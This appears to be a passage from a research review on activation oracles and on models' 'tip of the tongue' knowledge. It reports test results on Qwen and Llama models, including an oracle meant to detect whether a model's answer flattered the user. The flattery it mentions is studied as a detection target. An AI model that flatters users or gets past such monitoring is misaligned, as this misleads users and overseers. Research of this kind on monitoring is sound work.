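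Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for such habits in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026). When they asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it gave "10" and "12" for every problem, including one whose answer was −8369. These seem to be the oracle's equivalent of Qwen's "apple". They also took 54 pieces of neutral text that a model had written both when a problem was complete and when it lacked necessary information. The words were identical, but the model's state should have differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases.

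In another test, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. About 5% remained after excluding the cases that a model could solve from the preceding text, so the text accounted for roughly half of the oracle's successes. On multiple-choice questions about the same kind of event, the oracle scored 66% and a reader of the text scored 47%. There were only 15 questions, so the gap is about three answers.

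A default answer can also hide information. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles made from Qwen models often say "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether a model's answer was flattering the user, one oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But when they compared its scores for "Yes" and "No" instead of counting its answers, the scores ranked a flattering case above an honest one 83% of the time. Bauer and colleagues blame much of the poor performance in earlier tests on this bias. The bias may not explain all of it, since Jakkli and colleagues used the same kind of ranking measure in their flattery test and got only 60%.

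Bauer and colleagues also report a task in which an oracle again had to explain why a model was about to change course. Given the activations of the last 50 tokens, the oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5, higher than the same base model scored when it read the full text. Given only the final activation, the oracle averaged 1.26. The result is modest, but neither a fixed guess nor the visible text easily explains it.

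### Words on the tip of the tongue

People sometimes know a word but can't produce it, and feel sure they would recognize it. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, looked for something similar in six Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words, chosen to cover a range of frequencies. The models named about 90% of the words that appear in film subtitles, so most of the English list consists of rarer words.

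A word counted as a failure if a model missed it in all 21 attempts. When asked for the word for a belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" every time. The correct answer was "unilateralism", which the model chose from four options and produced in all 20 attempts when given its first letter.

The recognition test offered the target with three foils. One was a random word of similar length and within a factor of about 2.2 in frequency. The others were a word with similar spelling and a word with a similar definition, neither matched on frequency. The models saw the options in four orders and had to pick the target in at least three. If they guessed independently and uniformly, they would pass 5.1% of the time (13/256). But a model usually picks the same word in every order, so one lucky choice is usually enough to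 pass. Xia and colleagues measured the guessing rate by keeping each model's choices and changing which option counted as the target, and found a rate of 24.0% in English.

| Result for words the models failed to name | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized among four options | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Expected from guessing | 24.0% | 23.3% |
| Recognized, corrected for guessing | 85.1% | 71.8% |
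| Named on another 20 attempts with no clue | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Named on 20 attempts with the correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Named with a wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

Models recognize the target more often than blind guessing explains, but they could also choose the option that best fits the definition without having known the word. To measure this, Xia and colleagues replaced the target with the closest word that was not a correct answer. Four models chose this decoy in 28% to 41% of cases. They chose the real target 48 to 61 percentage points more often. This difference is an upper limit on how much knowing the word contributes, because the decoy fits the definition less well than the target does.

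The first letter raised naming by 50.3 points in English and 29.8 in Chinese, compared with simply trying again. This comparison accounts for the extra attempts, but not for how much a first letter helps anyone guess a word that fits. For a stricter baseline, Xia and colleagues gave the first letter of a decoy that fitted the definition about as well as the target. In English, the models produced the target in 61.8% of these cases and the decoy in 32.9%. The 28.9-point difference is the best estimate of the effect beyond informed guessing, though it comes from 44 definitions and could be anywhere from 8 to 48 points. In Chinese the difference was about one point, so informed guessing could explain the whole effect.

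The models' own reports did not help distinguish words they knew from words they didn't. Models could answer "TOT" (tip of the tongue) if they felt they knew the word but could not retrieve it. When Xia and colleagues asked right after rejecting a wrong answer, the odds of a "TOT" report were 1.06 times as high for words the models could recognize as for words they could not (95% interval 0.75 to 1.50). A useful report would have given a ratio well above 1. The frequency of these reports depended mainly on the model. On the English list, the fourteen models ranged from 4 reports for Gemma 3 27B to 1,468 for Mistral 7B.

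A model's reports about the missing word could also be about a different word. One model could name "adventure" from its definition, but in a new conversation it gave "E" as the first letter, apparently because the definition had led it to "escapade" instead. Xia and colleagues call this referent drift. In new conversations, models gave the right first letter for only 34% to 46% of the words they could name.

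Numbers calculated from the models predicted failures better than anything the models said. The variation in a model's sampled answers ranked a failure above a success 73% to 81% of the time, and a classifier reading its activations did so 58% to 72% of the time. The models' stated confidence was close to chance, at 50% to 59%. The average failure rate of the other five models on the same word did better than all three, at 86% to 93%, even though it uses no information from the model itself.
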